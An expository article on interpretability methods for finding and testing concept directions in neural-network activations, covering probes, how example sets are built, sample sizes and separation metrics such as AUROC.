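# Validating concept directions in neural networks against labelled examples

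## What is a concept direction, and what does testing one involve?

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that researchers claim represents a concept, such as fear, truth or positive sentiment. To test the claim, they take texts or images with known labels, measure how far each one lies along the direction, and check whether examples of the concept lie further along than the rest. The test is simple to run and common in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, but people can easily read too much into its results.

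### Activations and scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. After any given layer, every token has its own list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called the activation at that layer and token position. Models that generate text process text from left to right, so the activation at a token can also carry information about the tokens before it. For example, the activation at the last word of a restaurant review may reflect the whole review. Image classifiers also have layers and activations, but their input is not a sequence of words.

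An activation of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A concept direction is a vector u of length one in the same space. The score of an example is the dot product of u with the example's activation h, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

s = u · h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d

In a toy layer with only two numbers and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), a sentence with activation (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. A sentence with activation (1, 1) is less far along u and scores 1.4. A sentence at (6, 0) also scores 3.6, although it is far from (2, 3), because the line between those two points is at right angles to u. The score measures only how far an activation lies along u and ignores all other dimensions. Adding the same vector to every activation changes every score by the same amount, so the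 zero point means little and the comparison between examples is what matters. Some researchers also divide the score by the length of the activation, which gives the cosine similarity and can change the order of the examples. The points (2, 3) and (6, 0) have the same dot product with u, but their cosines with u are about 1.00 and 0.60.

The simplest way to get a direction from labelled examples is to subtract one average from another. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for personality traits, where the positive examples are prompts that tell the model to be outgoing and the negative examples are prompts that tell it to be reserved:

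μ₊ = average of h(x) over the positives

μ₋ = average of h(x) over the negatives

u = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

This is the difference of means, scaled to length one. If the toy layer puts two positives at (4, 5) and (2, 5) and two negatives at (1, 0) and (−1, 2), the averages are (3, 5) and (0, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) used above.

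A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to predict the label from the activation h, using the weighted sum w · h + b. The network stays fixed during this training. The weights w, scaled to length one, also define a direction.

The difference of the two averages and the probe's weights are both lists of d numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different kinds of mathematical object. Suppose someone rewrites a network so that the first number in every activation is ten times larger, and adjusts the next layer so that the outputs stay the same. The difference of the averages becomes ten times larger in that coordinate, while the probe's weight there has to become ten times smaller to give the same reading. The angle between the two directions therefore depends on a choice of scale that the concept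 does not determine.

### Why expect a direction at all?

The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that a network represents a concept along a straight line, though it need not do so. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple version, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. The score along u is then u · c₁ + u · c₂ + … + u · cₙ, and it isolates one concept if the vectors for the others are nearly at right angles to u. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such vectors. The mathematical results in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) imply that if few features are active at once, a single layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read.

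Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the idea a formal version based on counterfactual pairs. These are pairs of outputs that differ in the concept and in nothing else, such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". At its last layer a language model represents the text so far by a vector λ. It also has a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). The concept male-to-female has a linear representation in the word vectors if there is one vector v such that

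γ("queen") − γ("king") = αv, with α > 0,

and the same holds for every other pair, each with its own positive α. The link to scores takes one more line. The log odds that the model will continue with "queen" rather than "king" are λ · γ("queen") − λ · γ("king"), which equals α(λ · v). So if the hypothesis holds for this concept, the dot product of the text's vector with v settles the odds between the two words, up to the factor α. Park and colleagues define a matching direction on the side of the input, from pairs of contexts such as one about "he" and one about "she". Adding that direction to λ raises the probability of the target concept and leaves alone any concept that can vary independently of it.

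They then looked for directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The concepts included verb endings, plurals, country and capital, and pairs of languages. For each concept, they computed a direction from all the word pairs except one and projected the remaining pair onto it. The real pairs lined up with the direction much better than random pairs of words did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

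Word pairs don't work for every concept, however. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. So there is no list of counterfactual words for truthfulness. A pair can also fit several concepts at once. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng therefore take differences between the activations of whole contrasting prompts, scale each difference to the same length, and average them. Most recent work on language models uses whole texts in a similar way.

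*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why training might produce concept directions. It analyses a simplified model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word, and proves that, with the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) turns the difference vectors of all the pairs for a concept towards one common direction. For truth, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, drawn from earlier experiments on synthetic data. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so keeping track of which kind of text this is helps prediction.

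The hypothesis does not hold for every feature. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list features that networks represent in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. These examples refute the strong claim that all features are directions. The weak claim that some features are directions is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed feature was not one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They illustrate this with a small model that other researchers had trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when they classified the stone on a square as black or white, but 99% when they classified the same stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the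 opponent.

### From image classifiers to character traits

In 2013, work on word vectors found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought linear probes to deep learning. They fitted one at each of many layers of image classifiers to predict the classes that the networks were learning. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended this to any concept that a user could illustrate with a few dozen pictures. They trained a classifier to tell pictures of a concept, such as striped things, from random pictures, and called the vector at right angles to its boundary a concept activation vector. As a check, they sorted pictures that were not used in training. When they ranked photographs of neckties by a vector for "model women",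 the top three all showed women wearing neckties. After 2022, the work shifted mainly to language models. Lee and colleagues count two new papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis" in that year and 447 in 2025. Recent work also covers character traits and emotions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, computed vectors for 240 traits, such as "methodical" and "flippant", in three open models, and Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did so for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

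### The steps of the test

Stripped of variations, the test runs as follows.

1. Collect positive examples, which have the concept, and negative examples, which lack it. Set some of each aside.
2. Compute a direction from the remaining examples, or take one that somebody else has computed.
3. Choose the layer and the token position at which to read the activations.
4. Run the network on the held-out examples and compute the score of each.
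5. Compare the scores of the positives with those of the negatives.

In practice the middle steps overlap, because a direction is specific to the layer it came from. Researchers often compute a direction for each layer and then pick the layer that works best.

Park and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on a small scale. They computed a French-to-Spanish direction in LLaMA-2 from pairs of translated words, then used it to score passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia that they had not used to compute it. The Spanish passages scored higher, as expected. They also scored the same passages along the male-to-female direction, which did not separate the two languages. Without this second measurement, a reader could not rule out that many directions in the model separate French from Spanish.

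The examples in the fourth step must be new because activation space has so many dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any d + 1 points, whatever their labels. With a few hundred examples and several thousand dimensions, a probe can get every training example right even if the labels are random. Choosing a layer raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because using the test examples to pick the best of thirty layers makes that layer look somewhat better than it is.

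There is no standard token position to read. The personality study reads the final token of the prompt. Lu and colleagues average over every token of the model's response. Sofroniew and colleagues average over a story from its fiftieth token onwards, reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then, but for a user's message they read only the colon just before the model's reply. The choice of position somewhat changes what is measured, because a text may mention fear at one word and be about something else by the last.

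The best layer to test at least follows a pattern. In Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, the probes did better with almost every step towards the output. This is partly to be expected, since they were predicting the same classes that the last layer is trained to predict. In language models, studies of sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness mostly get their clearest results near the middle layers; one that Lee and colleagues cite found layer 15 of 28 to be best. However, the proofs of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch with the experiments as an open problem.

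### What a good result may be taken to support

If the positive examples do score higher, saying that the model "represents" the concept could mean any of three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a linear reader can recover it from the activations. Lee and colleagues define this for a fixed model, layer, feature and input distribution. They call the feature linearly represented if some linear map of the activations predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Good separation on held-out examples is direct evidence of this, at least for inputs like those in the test.

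A stronger claim is that the direction stands for this concept and not for something correlated with it. Klein (2026) gives an arithmetic example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and define N the same way for the food. Compare the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N. Under s₂, reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5 and the others score 0 or 0.5, so both scores separate the service labels perfectly. But rewriting only the sentence about the food can change s₂, and further testing on service labels alone would never reveal this. Probes are open to this problem by construction. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness as well.

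The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction, meaning that its later layers depend on the information the direction carries when they produce the output. Scores cannot establish this, because computing them does not change the network. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before it had been trained, and the error rate fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% on the network's random layers. The probes could identify the digit more accurately from those layers than from the pixels, even though the network had not yet learned to use that information.

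Evidence that a model uses a direction has to come from intervention. Researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs, or remove the activations' component along it, and check whether the output changes as expected for that concept. Kim and colleagues took a related approach in 2017, calculating how much a small shift towards "striped" would change a classifier's score for "zebra". Klein's study edits only the input text, so it limits its conclusions to what a score tracks in the text and leaves open what the model computes with it.

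## How are the examples made, and how many are needed?

A concept direction comes from comparing positive and negative examples, so it depends on both. The difference of means removes whatever the two sets have in common and keeps every average difference between them, whether or not it belongs to the concept. The negatives also determine what a direction must distinguish from the concept to pass the test.

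### What the negatives decide

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for politeness and collects polite requests as positives, such as "Might I trouble you for the report when you have a moment?" Under the simple version of the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of vectors for the concepts present. The relevant concepts in this invented case are politeness (p), being a request (r), formal wording (f) and hostility (q). The positives' activations average p + r + f, and the direction depends on what the researcher subtracts from that average.

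| Negative examples | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | "The river floods most springs." | p + r + f |
| Texts about other concepts (here other tones, half of them hostile) | "Oh good, another meeting." | p + r + f − ½q |
| Texts expressing the opposite | "Send me the report now, you idiot." | p + f − q |
| Contrast pairs (the same request in plain words) | "Send me the report." | p + f |
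| Near misses | "Staff must submit the report by noon." | p |

The choice of negatives also changes what the test can detect. If the negatives are random text, a direction that tracks only whether a text is a request will pass, because it ranks requests above everything else. If they are insults, a direction that tracks only the absence of hostility will rank every polite request above every rude one but score polite and plain requests the same. Near misses rule out both directions, but only because the researcher thought of requests and formality beforehand.

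Near misses can separate methods that look equally good on easier negatives. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, each with 36 positives, 36 random negatives and two to eight near misses. For the concept "references to JSON objects" (JSON is a data format), a near miss is code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON. They tested two methods. One used directions that a language-model agent had built from 25 sentences each, and the other used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Against all the negatives, the mean AUROC (the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative) was 0.892 for the directions and 0.877 for the oracle. Against the near misses alone, it was 0.856 and 0.756, so the gap grew from 0.015 to 0.100,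 though the exact figures are uncertain because each concept had so few near misses.

Using other concepts as negatives makes the direction's meaning depend on the rest of the list of concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues computed each emotion vector relative to the average of all the other emotions. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, object that most emotions on such a list are unpleasant. A vector for "calm" therefore points largely from unpleasant to pleasant, rather than from anxious to calm, and adding or removing emotions changes it.

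Contrast pairs avoid this by matching each positive example with its own negative. The word pairs of Park and colleagues are the strictest kind, and *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) adds 23 sets of 50 pairs, keeping word class, grammatical form and word frequency steady within each pair. This control is easiest with short texts. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark with 17 concepts, uses paired rewrites only for concepts expressed through local wording, and samples positives and negatives independently for concepts spread through a text's content.

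### Two million stories in pairs

Scherbakov and colleagues conclude from the "calm" example that, in general, a concept's name does not determine a direction, because the same concept can have several opposites and each gives a different contrast. They therefore treat a concept and its "antagonist" as a single unit, and built 1,036 such pairs on subjects relevant to AI safety, including honesty, cruelty, planning and computer security.

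The human input for each pair was a sentence or two of guidance, drafted with the help of language models. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", the guidance describes one agent that works towards the intended objective and another that exploits the reward system for credit without achieving that objective. A language model then generated a setup with a protagonist and some shared constraints, and wrote two stories from it, one for each pole. It did this for ten setups in each of ten genres (including diaries, memos and fables) and five languages, and a second language model did the same. This produced 10 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 stories per pole, and 2,072,000 across all pairs, at a cost of about $500.

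Scherbakov and colleagues computed each direction as a difference of means, skipping the first 50 tokens of each story, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did. They did this in the base and chat versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, six models with eight or nine billion parameters each.

The two stories in a pair share their cast and situation, so these largely cancel in the subtraction. The drawback is the one listed in the "opposite" row of the table. The direction for honesty against deception describes a contrast between two kinds of story, and even if it separates them well, that does not show where a story involving neither would fall.

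### Negatives that only lack the concept

In two sets from May 2026, the negative examples lack the concept instead. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, such as urgency, sarcasm and certainty. Each pair has two paragraphs on the same topic and in the same style. One strongly expresses the concept, and the other is close in meaning but lacks it. Fourteen language models from five companies wrote candidates, and a pair entered the set only if every model that had contributed to it agreed on the label.

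Human raters later found that some of the negatives were opposites after all. Henry reports that 31 people rated 180 of the pairs and found 119 (66%) clean. Fourteen of the 17 concepts did reasonably well, but none of the ten rated pairs for "moral valence" was clean, because the negatives described morally bad behaviour rather than behaviour with no moral side. Causation and deception had a milder form of the same fault. The companion paper *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) points out that no automatic separation test could have caught this, since a probe separates opposites perfectly. The resulting direction is stable and usable but misnamed. Scherbakov and colleagues also use opposites as negatives, but they avoid this problem by naming both poles.

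Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, put more work into deciding what the concept is, a step they call delineation. They covered only four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, they drafted a definition and had a language model write examples without seeing the draft. They then labelled the examples using both the draft and their intuition. When their labels relied on something the draft left out, they added it to the draft. They repeated this process two or three times.

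They then took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, one copy of a language model wrote a positive example with the same sentence structure, and another copy wrote a negative example. The instructions for negative examples ruled out "even showing the opposite" of the concept. In one template, Miss Anstice declares that she wants the girls to understand something. For ambition, the positive example was "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and the negative was "I need the followers to see this".

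Abdelwahab and colleagues relabelled every example with a language-model classifier and kept only the pairs whose two members received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. The classifier was 92 to 98% accurate when checked against human labels. For ambition and envy, they first dropped the examples on which their four annotators disagreed or hesitated too much, so those accuracies cover only the clear cases. The other two concepts had a single annotator.

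### Keeping the name out

A good example expresses the concept without naming it. A story in which someone checks the lock for the third time can express fear without containing the word. If the positive examples contain "fear" and the negative ones don't, a direction can separate them by detecting the word alone, even if the model has inferred nothing about the situation. Abdelwahab and colleagues therefore removed every pair in which either text contained the concept's name, a close synonym or a related form, such as "aspire" for ambition. In the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, the names are rare anyway. For the median pair of poles, no story contains the name of its own pole.

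Other words can still reveal the label. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. To measure how well such differences predict the label, Scherbakov and colleagues computed a difference of means from word and phrase counts, without a neural network, and used it to score held-out stories. The median AUROC was 0.986, and it barely changed when they removed the 107 most common function words. The lower scores were mostly on questions of values, where the poles use similar words in different senses. Egoism against altruism, for example, scored 0.719. So a near-perfect score on stories like these does not by itself show that the network represents more than vocabulary.

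The four-concept set has a milder form of the same weakness. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the word vectors that enter the first layer of Llama-3-8B, before the model has combined any words. A probe on these averages detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 91 to 92% for probes on the last token in the middle and final layers.

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether their directions depend on a small set of telltale words. For ten pairs, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with fillers such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the directions in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals, but one fell to 0.78. A small set of words is therefore unlikely to produce most of the directions. Vocabulary in general could still play a role, since hundreds of less distinctive words stayed in place.

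### When the writer is a language model

Language models have made example sets easy to produce, and some researchers use very small ones. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) builds its vectors for abstract concepts from ten generated sentences per pole. Larger projects generate more examples than they need and filter them. For the pair "bank" and "treasury", *AutoLexSteer* (2026) starts with 500 candidates and keeps about 130 after a check on wording, a check by a language model, a probe that tests whether the model separates the pair, and the removal of duplicates. The probe is a reasonable filter for examples used to build a direction, but it would be a poor filter for examples used to test one, because it removes those on which the direction might have failed.

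Agreement between models is weaker protection than it looks. In Henry's set, about 72% of the pairs for "exfiltration" (moving data out without permission) originally had their labels the wrong way round, despite the requirement of unanimity. The effect on the direction is easy to work out. If a fraction e of the pairs have swapped labels, the average of the supposed positives is (1 − e)μ₊ + eμ₋, the average of the supposed negatives is (1 − e)μ₋ + eμ₊, and their difference is

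(1 − 2e)(μ₊ − μ₋).

With e = 0.72 the factor is −0.44. After scaling to length one, the direction points exactly backwards, and held-out pairs with the same errors would still score better than chance along it. Henry corrected the labels and recomputed the results. He also suspects errors in the deception labels, because deception was the only concept on which a trained classifier did not reach the top score in any of six models.

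A writer's habits are harder to detect in a set of examples than wrong labels are. Abdelwahab and colleagues note that one model wrote all their examples, including the test examples, from one prompt, so the accuracy they measured may not carry over to other text. Henry used fourteen writers, which reduces the effect of any one writer's quirks, but he points out that all fourteen are language models of the same general type. His pairs might reflect how such models depict urgency rather than urgency itself. He describes an experiment that would settle this, a comparison with pairs written by people, but has not run it.

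Using existing texts avoids this problem, but a probe may then learn a text's domain instead of the concept. Where *PoolBench* samples positives and negatives independently, it tries to prevent this by taking them from sources in different domains. This may not work, because a domain that supplies only positives still predicts the label. *PoolBench* also requires each concept to span at least three domains, which makes the shortcut harder to learn. Deference spans only two, because there was no second sizable English collection.

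### How many examples

The number of examples needed depends on whether the researcher needs the order of the scores or the direction itself. Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from samples of different sizes, tested them on held-out stories, and compared directions built from separate samples of the same size. The ranges cover three models.

| Stories per pole | Median AUROC | Cosine between two independent directions |
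|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Two researchers who each use eight stories per pole could both report decent separation for the same concept even though their directions are more than 60 degrees apart.

A simple model explains this. Treat each estimated direction as the true difference of means plus a random error, whose squared length shrinks in proportion to 1/N when there are N stories per pole. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true difference. The cosine between the two estimates is then roughly

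1 / (1 + k/N),

where k compares the scatter of single stories with the distance between the two averages. The measured cosines at N = 8 imply a k between about 9 and 12.5. Put back into the formula with N = 128, these values predict cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found.

Under the same model, an estimated direction can separate positives from negatives before repeated estimates agree closely, because errors in both estimates lower their cosine, while only one estimate's error affects separation. If two estimates have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.66 with the true direction, since 0.66 × 0.66 is about 0.43. Along either estimate, the averages of new positives and negatives are about two thirds as far apart as they would be along the true direction, which for many concepts is enough to rank most positives above most negatives.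 In Qwen3-8B, separation was still improving between 64 and 128 stories, with half the concept pairs gaining more than 0.005 in AUROC.

Matching the examples reduces the number needed. In the table, the samples for the two poles are independent. When Scherbakov and colleagues paired each story with its counterpart from the same setup, directions from separate sets of 250 pairs agreed at 0.988 to 0.990, which corresponds to a k of about 3. By this estimate, matching had roughly the same effect as using four times as many stories. Henry's figures are similar. He split his 250 pairs in half, and the directions from the two halves agreed at 0.970 on average in seven models, but at only 0.760 in an eighth, Gemma-2-2B.

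Some concepts need more examples than others. Directions for leadership styles settled quickly, while truthfulness against lying and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% in every model. The slow pairs tend to be those whose poles use similar words. A pilot with eight stories per pole gives a fair idea of which concepts will need more, because its AUROC correlates at about 0.8 with how well the direction later settles. The pilot may be enough for sorting texts, but anyone comparing directions by their angle needs a hundred examples or more and should report how well directions from independent halves of the examples agree.

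### New languages, new writers and real text

A direction that no longer changes as examples are added may still fit only the kind of text that produced it. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore left out all stories in one language, computed the directions from the rest, and scored the omitted stories. They did the same for each genre and for each of the two writers.

| Group left out | Median AUROC on that group | Median cosine with the group's own direction |
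|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| Genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| Writer | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The result for languages is the most informative, because stories in Russian and Spanish share few written words. For genres and writers, shared vocabulary could explain much of the success. Unlike the AUROC, the cosines show that changing the writer alters the direction more than changing the language or genre does. With hundreds of matched stories on each side, random error alone would leave a cosine of about 0.99 between the two writers' directions. The cosine is near 0.87, so the difference comes from the choice of writer itself.

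All these stories are synthetic. To see whether the directions work on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues took 128,000 exchanges between users and chatbots and 128,000 passages from the web. They scored every token by its cosine with each direction and ranked the texts by their highest-scoring tokens. For each pole they kept the top 128 texts from each source and marked the places where the score peaked. A language model then judged whether at least one marked passage clearly expressed the concept. In every model, each of the 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in one of the two sources, and more than 1,020 had at least 16. Broad contrasts of style, such as formal against casual, did best, and specialised ones, such as safe memory access against memory errors in code, did worst.

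This shows that the directions can find real instances of their concepts, but not that they detect them reliably. Of the 128 top-ranked texts out of 128,000, only about half (49 to 54%) contained a confirmed passage. Nobody labelled the other texts, so the number of real instances that the directions missed is unknown. The counts also don't show how many examples a keyword search would have found. Measuring detection on real text would require labelling a random sample of it, including texts that score low.

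## How is separation between positive and negative examples measured?

Scoring the held-out examples produces one set of scores for the positives and another for the negatives. Most studies report how often a positive outscores a negative, or the difference between the two average scores. Other measures matter more for using the direction as a detector.

### Order and distance

AUROC measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives. It is the fraction of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Suppose four positives score 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and five negatives score 1.0, 0.2, −0.1, −0.6 and −1.1. The positives at 2.1 and 1.4 score higher than all five negatives, and the other two score higher than every negative except the one at 1.0. The positive therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 18 of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is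 0.90. A direction unrelated to the concept has an expected AUROC of 0.5, though the measured value varies widely in small samples.

The count of 18 is also the Mann–Whitney U statistic, long used to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. A quicker way to compute it is to rank all nine scores from lowest to highest, add the ranks of the positives (5 + 6 + 8 + 9 = 28), and subtract the smallest possible sum of four ranks (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10).

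Cohen's d measures distance:

d = (mean of positives − mean of negatives) / pooled standard deviation

In the example, the means are 1.175 and −0.12 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.783, so d is about 1.65. Dividing by the standard deviation allows comparison between models whose activations differ in size. For posts about self-harm, *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) reports raw gaps ranging from 3.1 in one model to 6,767 in another.

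If both groups have normal (bell-shaped) distributions with equal variance, each measure determines the other:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 appears because the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score alone. For d = 1.65 the formula gives 0.88, close to the 0.90 from counting. d values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. Near the top of the scale, AUROC therefore barely differs between a good direction and a better one, while d keeps growing.

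The formula fails when the distributions have other shapes. If the highest positive scored 21 instead of 2.1, the AUROC would stay at 0.90, because it depends only on the order of the scores in each pair, which wouldn't change. But d, which depends only on the means and variances of the two distributions, would fall to 0.91, because the outlier increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than it increases the gap between the means.

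Separation can also be measured without choosing a direction. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) divided the average distance between examples of different classes by the average distance within a class. In gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, the ratio was 1.41 for sentences about computer science and Shakespeare, but 1.01 for hateful and non-hateful tweets. A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out a direction that separates the classes well, although they interpreted the 1.01 as a collapse of separation. The model's activations have 2,880 dimensions. If the examples scatter equally in all of them and one direction separates the classes with d = 3, the ratio for Euclidean distance is √(1 + 9/5760), or about 1.001, even though the AUROC along that direction is 0.98.

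### Thresholds, pairs and rankings

Acting on a score requires choosing a threshold. The table applies four other common measures to the same nine scores where possible.

| Measure | How to compute it | In the example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold | Share of examples on the correct side | 8/9 at 0.25, 7/9 at 0.5 | How far examples lie from the threshold |
| Paired accuracy | Share of contrast pairs in which the positive outscores its own negative | Needs matched pairs | Whether scores are comparable between pairs |
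| Average precision | Go down the ranking, note at each positive what share of the examples so far are positive, and average these shares | (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.89 | Negatives that score below every positive |
| True-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate | Set the threshold so that a chosen share of negatives exceeds it, then count the positives above it | 2/4 at 0%, 4/4 at 20% | The order of scores at all other thresholds |

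Scores can rank positive examples above negative ones well and still give poor accuracy at a particular threshold. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, asked language models whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned the environment, and scored each sentence by the probability of "yes". Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B ranked the sentences almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.969 and 0.973. But when sentences were classified as environmental only if "yes" was more probable than "no", the models' accuracies were 86.4% and 93.0%, respectively. These scores came from the models' answers, but scores along a concept direction can have the same problem.

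A researcher can move the threshold but should not use the test texts to choose it. Hazenoot and colleagues set the threshold for their concept vectors on separate validation texts. Setting it on the test texts would have raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 3.8 at most. The effect on F1 was larger, averaging 2.1 points and reaching 25 in the worst case. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) with recall (the share of positives that are flagged).

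Paired accuracy is the least strict measure for contrast pairs. Suppose three pairs score (5, 4), (3, 2) and (1, 0), with the positive first. The positive scores higher in every pair, so paired accuracy is 100%. AUROC compares every positive with every negative, and the positive scores higher in six of those nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. The topic of each pair shifts both of its scores, so no single threshold separates the positives from the negatives. Paired accuracy measures how often editing the concept moves the score in the right direction, while AUROC also depends on how large that movement is compared with the differences between texts.

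Pairs can also distort the score of a cross-validated probe, which researchers train repeatedly on most of the examples and test on the rest. *PoolBench* reports AUROCs, averaged over three models, of 0.39 for causation and 0.41 for hedging, both built from paired rewrites. It attributes such results to a limit in what the models represent, but if the models only lacked the information, the AUROC should be about 0.5. The random splits may have separated the two members of a pair, so that the probe trained on a passage with one label and was tested on a nearly identical passage with the opposite label. Keeping both members on the same side of each split would rule this out.

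Average precision depends on the share of positives in the test set. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to detect mistakes in a model's calls to software tools, points out that the chance level of the closely related area under the precision-recall curve equals this share, whereas the chance level of AUROC is always 0.5. In the example, the share is 4/9, or 0.44. If the test set contained ten copies of each negative, AUROC would still be 0.90, but average precision would fall from 0.89 to 0.63. Average precision is therefore comparable only between test sets with similar shares of positives.

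### Why a high AUROC may not be enough for detection

Suppose the scores of positive and negative examples are normally distributed with equal variance, and the AUROC is 0.95, which most researchers would call excellent. The distance between the two means, d, is then √2 × 1.645, or about 2.33 standard deviations. To let through only 1% of negatives, the threshold must also lie about 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. This puts it at the mean of the positives, so the detector misses about half of them.

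Suppose a detector flags 50% of positives and 1% of negatives, and one input in a thousand is positive. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 50 of the 100 positives and 999 of the 99,900 negatives. Only 50 of the 1,049 flagged inputs, or 4.8%, are positive. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it does not depend on how rare positives are.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many positives when its threshold is set to limit false positives. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of positives at a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the choice of negatives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and calculated that, if 2% of cases were attacks, 11.7% of alarms would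 be correct with ordinary negatives but only 3.9% with difficult ones.

When false alarms are a serious problem, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests reporting recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. This requires many negatives, because with only 100, a single high-scoring text determines the threshold. Balasubramanian and Feizi's test used 36 random negatives per concept, which is too few to measure a 1% rate.

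A direction can be good evidence about what a network encodes even if it can't be used to trigger an alarm in practice. An AUROC of 0.95 on well-chosen examples means that the concept is largely decodable.

### From token scores to one score per text

All these measures need one score per text. Researchers can read a single token, usually the last, or combine all the tokens. For the mean, it doesn't matter whether a researcher averages the activations first or the scores:

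u · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n = (u · h₁ + … + u · hₙ)/n

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of monitors for Google's models, uses this average as its basic linear probe. With a maximum, unlike an average, it matters whether tokens are scored before or after the maximum is taken. The highest token score belongs to an actual token, but taking the maximum of the activations usually means taking the largest value of each coordinate separately, which can produce a combination of values that no token had.

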